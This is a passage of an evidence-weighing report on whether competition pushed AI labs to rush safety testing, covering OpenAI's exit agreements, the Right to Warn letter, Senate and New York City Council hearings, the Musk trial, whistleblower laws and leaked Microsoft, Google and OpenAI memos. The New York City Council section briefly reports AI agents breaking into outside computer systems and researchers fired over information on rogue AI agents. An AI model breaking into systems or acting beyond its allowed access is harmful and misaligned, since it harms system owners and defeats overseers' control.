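Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, exposed the agreement on 17 May, the day Leike posted his explanation. It forbade former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or acknowledging that the agreement existed. In a passage Willison quotes on his blog, Piper wrote that anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all the company equity they had already earned, which she thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

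thezvi reproduces her explanation of how the contract worked. OpenAI paid its staff partly in "profit participation units", which many employees valued at more than their base salary. New employees signed paperwork saying that when they left, they would have to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their units. A general release is usually just a waiver of legal claims, so even a careful reader might have seen nothing unusual in this. The document that OpenAI gave people on their way out was much longer and included the ban on criticism. Signing it didn't make their money safe either, because they could sell their units only at events run by the company, and OpenAI could refuse to let them take part.

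The ban covered both secrets and opinions about public information. For example, Piper wrote that a former employee might have breached it by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest published paper was poor. She added that the other leading labs had no similar policy.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. He estimated that the equity he was giving up made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and TIME put the equity at roughly $2 million. Refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still barred him from revealing its secrets. OpenAI later said it would not cancel anyone's vested units, so he may not have lost the money. He couldn't have known this when he refused, so his willingness to give up so much is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right.

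The company changed course within a week. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes an 18 May post in which Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the exit documents should not have contained the threat, that he was embarrassed by it, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

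Vox then published documents that made this harder to believe. Business Insider reported that one of them, dated 10 April 2023, set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity and gave it sweeping powers over the units. Altman had signed it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. But according to a passage of the Vox report that Hasnain reproduces, Kwon had signed a termination letter that stated the 60-day rule in plain language. The signatures show that each man had signed a document containing the threat, but they don't prove that either knew about it, because executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely.

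On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees, saying that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. A spokesperson told CNBC, in a report carried by NBC Los Angeles, that the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". In a statement quoted by Quartz, OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from existing ones, unless the company had also agreed not to criticise the employee.

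Because of that exception, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said that OpenAI was releasing only "a majority" of past employees. The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noted that few people had publicly confirmed their release. Its title refers to statements that some internet companies publish saying they have never received a secret government order. If a company receives one that it cannot legally disclose, it takes the statement down. A former employee could likewise announce that no agreement prevents them from criticising OpenAI, which would make the silence of others more informative.

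The agreement limits how much anyone can learn from what former staff said before late May 2024. Hundreds of them had said nothing against OpenAI, but little can be inferred from their silence if speaking could have cost them most of their savings. Until Piper's report, an outsider could have taken it as a sign that they were mostly content.

Praise is a little more informative, because the contract forbade criticism but did not require compliments. When Sutskever left, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and Fortune (2024) took this to suggest that safety concerns were not his reason for going. This is some evidence against the idea that everyone who left was alarmed. But people are often polite when they leave, and according to Tech Brew, one of Sutskever's memos opened with a list of Altman's faults, the first of which was "Lying".

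### The text of the letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is about AI companies in general, although most of its thirteen signatories had worked at OpenAI. It opens with the signatories' belief in AI's potential benefits, then lists risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI systems that might end in human extinction. It notes that the companies themselves have acknowledged such risks.

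The signatories' argument is mostly that AI companies hold much private information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The companies have only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public, and they have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. The signatories doubted that the special governance structures AI labs had adopted would be enough to overcome those incentives.

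That leaves employees as some of the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements allow them to raise concerns only with the companies themselves. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks aren't yet regulated. An employee who believes that a lab tested a model too hastily may have no legal violation to report.

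The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. They should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested financial benefits.
2. They should provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. They should support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can also raise concerns with the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
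4. They should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request is the most demanding because a lab that agrees to it gives up some control over its secrets. The signatories softened it by accepting that employees should first try an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, they wanted employees to be free to go to the public.

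OpenAI dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard paperwork twelve days before the letter appeared, so it had already met much of the first request. The other three requests were for new commitments.

Seven signatories gave their names and six stayed anonymous. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind.

| Employer | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Then at OpenAI | 0 | 4 |
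| Formerly at OpenAI | 5 | 2 |
| Then at Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 |
| Formerly at Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 |

Five of the thirteen signatories still worked at a lab. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only one of them to sign by name, and the current OpenAI employees all signed anonymously. Their anonymity is consistent with the letter's claim that some signatories feared retaliation, but it doesn't show whether that fear was justified. Kokotajlo and Saunders signed by name, but Leike's name does not appear. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three prominent AI researchers outside the companies, endorsed the letter.

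The signatories didn't allege that any lab had rushed a release. They named no model, launch date or skipped test, and they wrote about "releasing" only confidential information. The letter doesn't contain the words "race", "rival" or "competitor". They came closest to describing commercial pressure in the phrase about financial incentives, but those were incentives to avoid oversight, and a company with no competitors would have them too.

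### How the letter became a warning about a race

The idea of a race came from an interview in which Kokotajlo told the New York Times that OpenAI's staff were excited about building AGI and "they are recklessly racing to be the first there", according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The Times also reported the group's view that OpenAI was putting profits and growth first. Benton Institute's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024) keeps the newspaper's headline, which presents Kokotajlo's description of OpenAI as a warning from "insiders".

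Barrabi (2024) went further. His New York Post article, *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT*, reported that the whistleblowers claimed companies such as Google and OpenAI were "locked in a reckless race". He listed Anthropic among the signatories' employers, though the only connection was that Nanda used to work there. Readers could easily have concluded that staff at three labs had jointly accused their employers of racing one another.

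In a PBS interview published by Bennett and Hudgins, the NPR reporter Bobby Allyn said he had spoken to one member of the group that day. In his summary, the employees thought OpenAI was chasing profits and market share too aggressively and releasing products too quickly. Companies win market share from competitors, so this comes closer to a claim of race pressure than anything in the letter. But it is a reporter's paraphrase and doesn't mention a specific product or date.

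Kokotajlo's remark describes a race, since hurrying to be first implies that someone else might get there sooner. He had worked at OpenAI for two years, so his impression of his colleagues' motives deserves some weight. But it is still an opinion, and he didn't tie it to a particular decision or explain what OpenAI would have done differently without competitors.

Platformer found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the Times article. He said some employees believed that Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this when the article appeared. Kokotajlo's account is hearsay because he was reporting what others believed, but an approval email or a test log could settle the claim. Even if it were true, it would not show that Microsoft released the model without proper testing because of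 competition from a rival.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also set up a hotline for employees to raise concerns anonymously. The hotline partly met the second request, which also included a route to regulators and an independent organisation.

Platformer was sympathetic to the signatories but complained that they had failed to connect their fears to their companies' products and decisions. It suggested that their contracts forbade them to say more. There are two good reasons to take this explanation seriously, although it is convenient for the signatories, since a person with nothing specific to reveal could say the same. First, the exit agreements turned out to be real and about as harsh as former employees had said, and OpenAI apologised for them. Second, people who spoke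 anonymously at around the same time did provide specifics, about refused requests for chips and later, in July, about the week of tests on GPT-4o.

The letter is good evidence that AI company employees faced serious barriers to speaking out, because the signatories were describing contracts and fears they knew at first hand, and OpenAI's own documents corroborate the most serious part of their account. Their testimony adds less on financial incentives, since outsiders can also see that a company valued in the tens of billions might prefer to avoid regulation. The letter provides almost no evidence of race pressure. The signatories didn't claim that a lab had cut time or resources, that a rival was the reason, or that safety work had suffered as a result. Those claims come from Kokotajlo's interview.

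OpenAI's concessions in May changed this less than it might seem. A former employee whom the company had released could now call it reckless without risking a fortune. But launch schedules, test logs and messages explaining deadlines would normally still be confidential, and someone would need that kind of evidence to show that a particular model had been released too soon because of a rival.

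## Formal complaints and testimony under oath

Courts and regulators can make a company hand over the launch schedules, test logs and messages that former employees usually can't publish. Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution, and questioners can press them for the model or date that a resignation post leaves out. Between 2024 and 2026, insiders made claims about AI labs in a complaint to the US securities regulator, at a Senate hearing, in a lawsuit over OpenAI and before the New York City Council. Most of the questions weren't about haste, so the public learned less about race pressure than it could have.

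### The complaint to the securities regulator

In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint about OpenAI with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, sent a follow-up letter to the SEC's chairman on 1 July. According to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, the newspaper that published the letter got it from Senator Chuck Grassley's office.

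The letter was about OpenAI's agreements with its staff and did not allege hurried work. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's law firm, lists four alleged violations:

- OpenAI's bans on criticism made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
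- Staff had to keep the agreements secret, even though the agreements themselves broke securities rules.
- Staff had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

These are all contract terms, so anyone with the paperwork can check them, and the whistleblowers gave the SEC copies.

The complaint may have gone further than the letter. Kohn (2024) wrote in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that it also sought an investigation of "underlying issues or misconduct" that staff might have been too intimidated to disclose. He gave no example, and his firm says the complaint's details must stay confidential to protect the integrity of the investigation. Nothing public suggests that the complaint mentions rushed tests, though it could. The press release mentions that OpenAI and other companies "race to develop artificial intelligence", but only as background.

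The choice of regulator also explains the narrow focus. The SEC enforces securities law, and one of its rules forbids companies from impeding people from reporting possible securities violations to it. An evaluator who thinks a test was too short has little to report to the SEC unless the company misled investors about the test.

Grassley (2024) described both the complaint and the press report about GPT-4o's week of safety tests in a letter to Sam Altman on 1 August. But his three questions were about whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, how many employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. He didn't ask how long the tests had taken or who had set the launch date. He also wrote that employees had admitted OpenAI "squeezed" its safety protocols. In the press report, OpenAI's preparedness representative said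 the timing was squeezed but the week had been enough.

Kohn told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper couldn't determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. The SEC was still enforcing the rule in May 2026, when it fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that made staff give up whistleblower payments, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). The Foot Locker case closely resembles the fourth allegation against OpenAI. A similar penalty for OpenAI would confirm that its contracts were illegal but add no evidence about how the company tested its models.

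### The Senate hearing of September 2024

On 17 September 2024, four former insiders testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Senator Richard Blumenthal. Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, and William Saunders had worked on its alignment team for three years. Margaret Mitchell had researched AI ethics at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Meta. Their main statements about speed or rivals come from the hearing transcript (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*) and written testimony.

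| Witness | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Toner | Labs are under enormous pressure to "beat their competitors to market" and raise money | Her time on the board and her contacts in the industry |
| Toner | At some companies, the launch date determines how much safety work gets done | Not given; she named no company |
| Toner | Microsoft launched GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI | Public reports, though she was a director at the time |
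| Toner | OpenAI launched GPT-4o a day before a Google event that it knew might upstage it | Public reports; she had left the board |
| Toner | People at several companies want outside rules that would help them slow down | Hearsay |
| Saunders | OpenAI "repeatedly prioritized speed of deployment over rigor" | His judgement as an employee |
| Saunders | OpenAI often told customers a release date before deciding how much safety work to do | Inside knowledge, but he named no release |
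| Saunders | OpenAI was reluctant to adopt security measures that might slow its researchers | Inside knowledge, probably first-hand |
| Mitchell | Incentives inside Google pushed developers to launch products quickly | First-hand, from 2016 onwards |
| Harris | Facebook reduced viral videos in 2018, and TikTok filled the gap | First-hand, but about social media |
| Harris | Tech companies try only to avoid being the worst on trust and safety | A metaphor he knew at least two large companies used |

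Saunders's account of release dates is the most useful of these statements because it explains how testing time runs short. The company tells customers a release date, and the amount of safety work then depends on the time left and on office politics. He blamed the "enormous incentive" for companies to be seen as leading in AI. His account meets all three parts of the test, at least in general terms, because it describes a shortage of time, attributes it to competition and links it to reduced safety work.

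But a promise to a customer can create a deadline even when a company has no rival. Saunders inferred the role of competition from the company's incentives, and didn't claim to have heard an executive give it as the reason. His job was to research ways of controlling future systems, so he may have learned about release dates from colleagues. He also left in February 2024, before the disputed tests on GPT-4o. Blumenthal invited Mitchell to comment and moved on to foreign interference in elections without asking Saunders which release he meant or who had promised the date.

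Saunders's claims about his own work were better supported. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This could be checked against security logs. He also testified that the leaders of his former team, Superalignment, resigned after "struggling to get the resources they needed". This sworn statement supports the earlier complaints about computing power, but he didn't say that OpenAI had withheld the resources to keep up with a rival.

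*Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) contains the broadest statement about race pressure. Toner argued that even companies trying hard to do the right thing have a strong incentive to move as fast as they can, because labs need billions of dollars for data centres and can attract the best researchers only if they seem the most exciting place to work. She added that there is no clear standard for how much testing is enough. This is a good explanation of why race pressure might arise, but it isn't evidence that any particular launch was rushed.

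Toner had written that her time on the board taught her how fragile a company's internal safeguards are when money is at stake, and Blumenthal pressed her for specifics. She cited GPT-4 in India and GPT-4o, relying on public reporting for both. GPT-4o launched six months after she left the board, so her sworn testimony is not a second source for that story.

Toner was closer to the events in India because, as a director, she could testify directly to what Altman told the board. When Senator Josh Hawley asked about her earlier claim that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, she said she had been thinking partly of the joint safety board and Microsoft's breach. She also said she would answer only as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed, so testifying under oath didn't free her to disclose everything she knew.

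Hawley then read out Altman's Senate testimony that OpenAI tested extensively and brought in outside experts before every release, and asked Toner whether it was accurate. She said it was possible to describe the company's activities that way, and that the real questions were how much testing was enough and who decided. She then described a safety team that gets a product two weeks before launch and has to make the best of it. She added that she wasn't referring to a specific incident at OpenAI, though a reader could otherwise easily have taken the example as an accusation.

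Most of the questioning was friendlier. Blumenthal had said in his opening statement that companies were cutting corners, and he later asked whether they rewarded staff for "racing to the market". Mitchell and Harris replied that safety staff struggle to win promotion because they can't prove they prevented a disaster, a problem that could weaken safety work even at a company with no competitors. No lab sent a witness to dispute the answers.

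### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued the company and its leaders, accusing them of abandoning its charitable mission. In April 2025, twelve former employees, including Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, asked the court to accept a brief supporting one of his main arguments, that OpenAI's nonprofit should keep control of the business. They argued that without this control, the company would have more reason to cut corners on safety and less reason to honour a promise in its charter. The charter says OpenAI will stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does.

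That promise is one of the few formal commitments any lab has made about a race, and the signatories knew from their own work how seriously colleagues took it. But a brief of this kind is a legal argument from people who are not parties to the case, and they aren't cross-examined on it as witnesses would be. Their point about cutting corners was a prediction about a future structure.

The trial took place in a federal court in Oakland. Musk, the first witness, took the stand on 28 April 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman*, 2026). Testimony on liability ended in mid-May (Wang, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). Later that month the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The case therefore produced no ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or tested its models properly.

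Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and left in 2024 after the company disbanded her AGI readiness team, testified on 7 May. In testimony quoted by NeuronFeed, she said that people commonly talked about AGI and safety when she arrived, and that the company gradually became "more like a product-focused organization". Her first-hand account supports what Jan Leike had written about shiny products, but it doesn't explain why the change happened.

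As an example, Campbell testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial* (2026). Toner had described the same incident to the Senate, and it is probably the one behind Kokotajlo's complaint to the New York Times, which Microsoft denied when the article appeared. Three former insiders have now told much the same story, two of them under oath, so it is probably true. They may all have learned of it from the same internal discussions, though, so the board's approval records would be better evidence than more testimony.

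If the story is right, Microsoft skipped a safety review, which is more serious than giving reviewers too little time. Toner told the Senate that Microsoft was then planning a very big launch, which suggests a motive. Neither she nor Campbell is reported to have said that a rival set the schedule. Because the decision was Microsoft's, it is stronger evidence of OpenAI's weak control over its partner than of haste at OpenAI.

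On the eighth day of the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made a more serious claim about OpenAI itself. He contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Molo put this to an expert witness named Schizer, who replied that no board could accept such conduct. Schizer was testifying as an expert on how nonprofits should behave, and his answer assumed that Molo would prove the facts. His answer is therefore sworn testimony about governance and adds no evidence that anyone skipped a review.

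Much of the other questioning was about character. Former directors criticised Altman's honesty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman denied that OpenAI had tried to "steal a charity" and argued that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money. OpenAI's side argued that Musk had been happy with a for-profit company when he thought he could control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

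These exchanges matter for deciding whom to believe, but they have little bearing on how many days testers had, because neither side needed to prove that to win. A lawsuit over a particular launch would have given the lawyers a reason to call the person who set the date and to show the jury the messages setting it.

### The New York City Council hearing

By the time the New York City Council held its hearing on 5 October 2026, the public had become much more worried about AI. AI agents had broken into outside computer systems over the summer, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned in September with a warning that drew worldwide attention. The Council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited Coxon to testify. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, appeared remotely.

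Unlike the Senate, the Council also heard from the labs. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear only after the Council threatened to subpoena them. Musk's SpaceXAI did not attend even after a subpoena, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce it.

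The former employees talked about speed in general terms. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) quotes Coxon as saying the companies worked by the motto "Move fast, break things, fix them later". He thought this was acceptable for a photo-sharing app but not for the most powerful technology ever built. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he could compare the two labs from the inside, but his remark is a judgement about culture and doesn't identify a test that either company shortened. He also predicted that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, which is an opinion about the future that no questioner could check.

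Some reports used Turner's line that "we are racing to build and grow our own adversary" as their headline. He was answering a question from Menin about the technology race with China, and argued that an AI system with the wrong goals could become a more dangerous adversary than China. The remark was about national policy and is not evidence about pressure on staff at Google DeepMind.

The labs' choice of witnesses limited what the Council could find out about testing. According to Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, Alice Friend of Google and Shane Cahill of Meta all worked on policy, while Logan Graham led Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. Graham was therefore the best placed of the four to say how much time testers had and whether it had shrunk.

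In one of the most widely reported exchanges, Menin asked all four representatives to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Dwyer said she didn't know, and that even a 1% chance would be unacceptable. She added that labs shouldn't train models without an extremely strong case that people could keep them under control. This is a statement of principle, but it is useful because people can later compare it with what OpenAI does.

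Councilmembers also asked about a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue AI agents. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Dwyer said she wasn't involved in the decision and didn't know whether that was the reason. She added that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation. Her answer may well have been honest, but a company can answer truthfully under oath without revealing much if it sends someone who wasn't involved in the decision. A subpoena for the dismissal records, or for the manager who made the decision, would have been harder to satisfy without revealing more.

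### Where an employee can report a hurried release

Toner told the Senate that whistleblower laws may not protect staff who report worrying but legal practices, a concern the Right to Warn letter also raised. Saunders asked for protection that also covers reports of suspected harm to society. Legislators have since met part of that request.

California's SB 53 is the most directly relevant law. It protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. They must reasonably believe that the lab has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.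 Large developers must also give these staff a way to report anonymously inside the company.

SB 53 would probably protect an evaluator, but probably not a product manager who knows why a launch date moved. California's general whistleblower law does protect any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities. SB 53 doesn't cover disclosures to the press.

| Law or proposal | Status in October 2026 | Does it cover a hurried release that breaks no law? |
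|---|---|---|
| SEC whistleblower rules | In force | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Only if the danger is specific, substantial and catastrophic |
| EU AI Act, with the EU's Whistleblower Directive | Protection since August 2026 | Only if the release defeats the purpose of the Act's rules |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill, introduced in May 2025 | Yes, if the company fails to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |
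| New York's Labor Law | In force | Possibly, if the employee reasonably believes there is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| Illinois's Whistleblower Act | Amended version in force since January 2025 | Possibly, on similar grounds |
| New York City Council bill | Proposed | Probably not, because it rewards whistleblowers with a share of fines for violations |

The federal bill that Grassley sponsored would do the most to fill the gap Toner described. KSAT reported in October 2026 that Congress had been inactive on AI regulation. New York State's RAISE Act, a separate law that imposes safety duties on frontier labs, takes effect in January 2027.

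Whether a release is lawful increasingly depends on what the lab has promised. If its safety framework requires a particular test and staff skip it to meet a launch date, California can treat this as a violation, and an evaluator can report it. If the framework only promises "appropriate" testing, cutting testing from three weeks to one may not break any rule. The EU's code of practice gives a firmer benchmark of 20 business days for testing. The code is voluntary, but an employee of a lab that has signed it could report that testers got only five days, and the EU's AI Office could then ask the lab why.

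The harder problem is that the Californian, New York and Illinois laws and the federal bill all require, in some form, a specific danger. Testers who had too little time may have found nothing alarming, and their complaint is that nobody knows what a longer test would have revealed. The OpenAI researcher who reportedly found that GPT-4o might exceed the company's limit for persuasion did have a specific result to report, but only after the model was on sale.

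## Leaked memos and anonymous accounts from inside the companies

Employees whose complaints about a hurried release aren't covered by any of these laws can still go to a reporter. Some hand over documents or recordings, while others only describe what they know, on condition of anonymity. Leaked material from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI has shown what managers told their staff about competition, which former employees could often only guess at.

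### Reasons given at the time

Suppose a manager writes to a test team that a launch date will stand because a competitor is launching the following week. Six months later, one of the testers resigns and gives the same reason in a public post. The manager's message is better evidence because the manager was closer to the decision and wrote to colleagues who knew the project and could object to a false reason. By then the tester has heard other people's theories, read the press coverage and perhaps fallen out with the company. Even an honest person can remember a guess about the motive as something they knew.

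The manager's message could still mislead. Managers often pass on reasons they heard from someone else, and blaming a competitor is easier than admitting they agreed to a bad date. The message also records only what the manager intended that day. Tuesday's message would look just as damning in a newspaper even if the testers got another two weeks on Thursday.

A leaker who wants to show that the company is reckless has no reason to pass on messages that show it being careful. The reporter then picks the most striking sentences, so readers may see twenty words out of two thousand. The company could correct the impression by publishing the rest, but that would disclose more confidential material, and most companies prefer to issue a general statement. A recording of a meeting is somewhat harder to distort than a single message because it includes the questions as well as the answers, though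 readers still depend on the reporter's choice of passages.

### The Microsoft recording

In October 2022, Microsoft cut its ethics and society team to about seven people, down from a peak of roughly 30 in 2020. The team helped product designers anticipate harm from AI. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, published in March 2023, quotes audio of a meeting at which John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, explained the change to the team.

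Montgomery said the pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, was "very very high" to get OpenAI's newest models "into customers hands at a very high speed". He said much of the team would move to other parts of the company because of this pressure. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said he didn't think he would, because "unfortunately the pressures remain the same".

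This is strong evidence of a motive. Montgomery was carrying out the decision and explaining it to the people it affected, with no outside audience in mind, and Microsoft didn't dispute the recording in its published reply. He did have an ordinary reason to attribute the decision to his superiors, since it is more comfortable to tell a team that the chief executive wants something than that you want it yourself. He also told the staff "You don't have the view that I have" and compared the decision to a sausage with a lot of things ground up in it, which sounds as if he was leaving out some of the reasons.

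He doesn't mention a rival in the published quotes. Employees told Platformer that leaders had lost interest in the team's long-term thinking as Microsoft focused on shipping AI tools faster than its rivals. Platformer pointed to Google, noting that Microsoft had told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. But Microsoft gave investors that figure when it relaunched Bing with AI, months after the meeting. When the meeting took place in October 2022, ChatGPT had not come out and Google had no comparable consumer product. Microsoft's leaders may have been hurrying to gain an advantage without much fear that a rival would get ahead. Most people would still call that racing, but the recording doesn't establish race pressure in the strict sense, which requires that fear.

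The evidence that safety work suffered is mixed. Most of the people who left the team in October went to other jobs at Microsoft, and Montgomery argued that the company was putting more of this work inside product teams. On 6 March 2023, he told the remaining members that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all. Fortune (2023) wrote that it was easy to see this as the removal of "bothersome friction" at a time of frantic competition. However, Microsoft was laying off 10,000 people at the time, so competition is less necessary to explain this cut than the one in October. Microsoft said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over six years, both in its product teams and in a central office that writes rules and principles. Former members of the team replied that product designers often didn't know how to apply those principles, and that the team had shown them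 how.

In 2022 the team warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which uses an OpenAI model to make pictures from written descriptions, could produce near-copies of an artist's style if a user typed the artist's name, and suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in several test countries without blocking the names, while Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Someone with the records could settle this disagreement. Neither side claimed that the team had too little time to study the problem.

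### Google staff and the launch of Bard

Google opened Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, to the public in March 2023. A month later, Bloomberg published an account of the launch based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. Insurance Journal reprinted it as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

In this case the workers did name a rival, OpenAI. They said senior leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and became more willing to take risks. The leaders reasoned that the public might forgive the flaws of new products if Google called them experiments. That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, called a meeting of the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles and suggested that the group might have to compromise so the company could release products faster.

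Google scored its products for readiness in several categories, and engineers still needed 100% in some, such as child safety. But on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai said that "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something" and that this could be enough for a launch. Her remark connects the pace of releases with a lower standard, and she could influence that standard. Bloomberg doesn't make clear whether her words come from a document or from attendees' memories of the meeting four months earlier.

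The written messages are better preserved but less relevant to haste. Google asked employees to try Bard before the launch, and screenshots show one calling it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that Bard's instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash. In February an employee posted, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed that message and many agreed, though Bloomberg doesn't say how many. The messages reliably show what some staff thought of Bard before the public saw it, but none of those quoted mentions a deadline or OpenAI.

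According to people familiar with the matter, Gennai then overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team had found that Bard wasn't ready and could cause harm. Gennai replied that the decision had not been hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. In both accounts, the reviewers raised risks shortly before Google went ahead. The accounts differ on who made the decision and how seriously the decision-makers took the reviewers.

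GPT-4o's testers said they had too few days, whereas Bard's reviewers finished their evaluation but Google's leaders did not accept their conclusion. This could still be schedule pressure, because if the reviewers thought Bard needed more work before it was safe to launch, Google gave that work less time than they believed it needed. Employees also said generally that fast development left too little time to study potential harms, but the article gives no figures for how long any review took or used to take.

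The evidence of a cut in resources is weaker. In January 2023, Google laid off at least three members of the responsible AI team, including its head of governance and programs. But Google and its parent company laid off about 12,000 people, so the team could easily have lost three people without being singled out. A Google spokesperson, Brian Gabriel, said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams working on it.

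Some people at Google told Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. The article also quotes several critics by name, but not all of them had seen the events it describes. Margaret Mitchell, for example, who later testified to the Senate, had left Google in early 2021. The account of Bard rests mainly on documents and unnamed staff. These sources are good evidence that competition with OpenAI changed what Google was willing to release, but weaker evidence that the reviewers had too little time.

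### OpenAI's code red

Three years later, Google was catching up fast with OpenAI. It released its Gemini 3 model in November 2025, and on 1 December Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red". "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote, in a passage Fortune (2025) quoted from The Information, a technology news site. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) cited its own source, who said Altman called for a "surge" to improve the product.

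Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*, citing the memo obtained by the Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman wanted to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. Teams held daily calls, and some staff moved temporarily to the effort. Altman delayed work on advertising and on AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* says the Journal also reported that OpenAI had paused work on the Sora video app and on AGI. Worry about money lay behind the rivalry with Google, because OpenAI had signed deals worth $1.4 trillion and needed ChatGPT to help pay for them.

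OpenAI did not immediately respond when AP asked about the memo, but its executives were soon discussing it openly. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, described the code red as something many businesses do from time to time to sharpen their focus, according to Fortune (2025). A common practice can still be a response to a rival. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the company used a code red to "marshal resources in one particular area" and decide what else could wait. Because the company's own executives confirmed the shift in resources, outsiders have less need to trust the leaker here than in the Microsoft or Google case.

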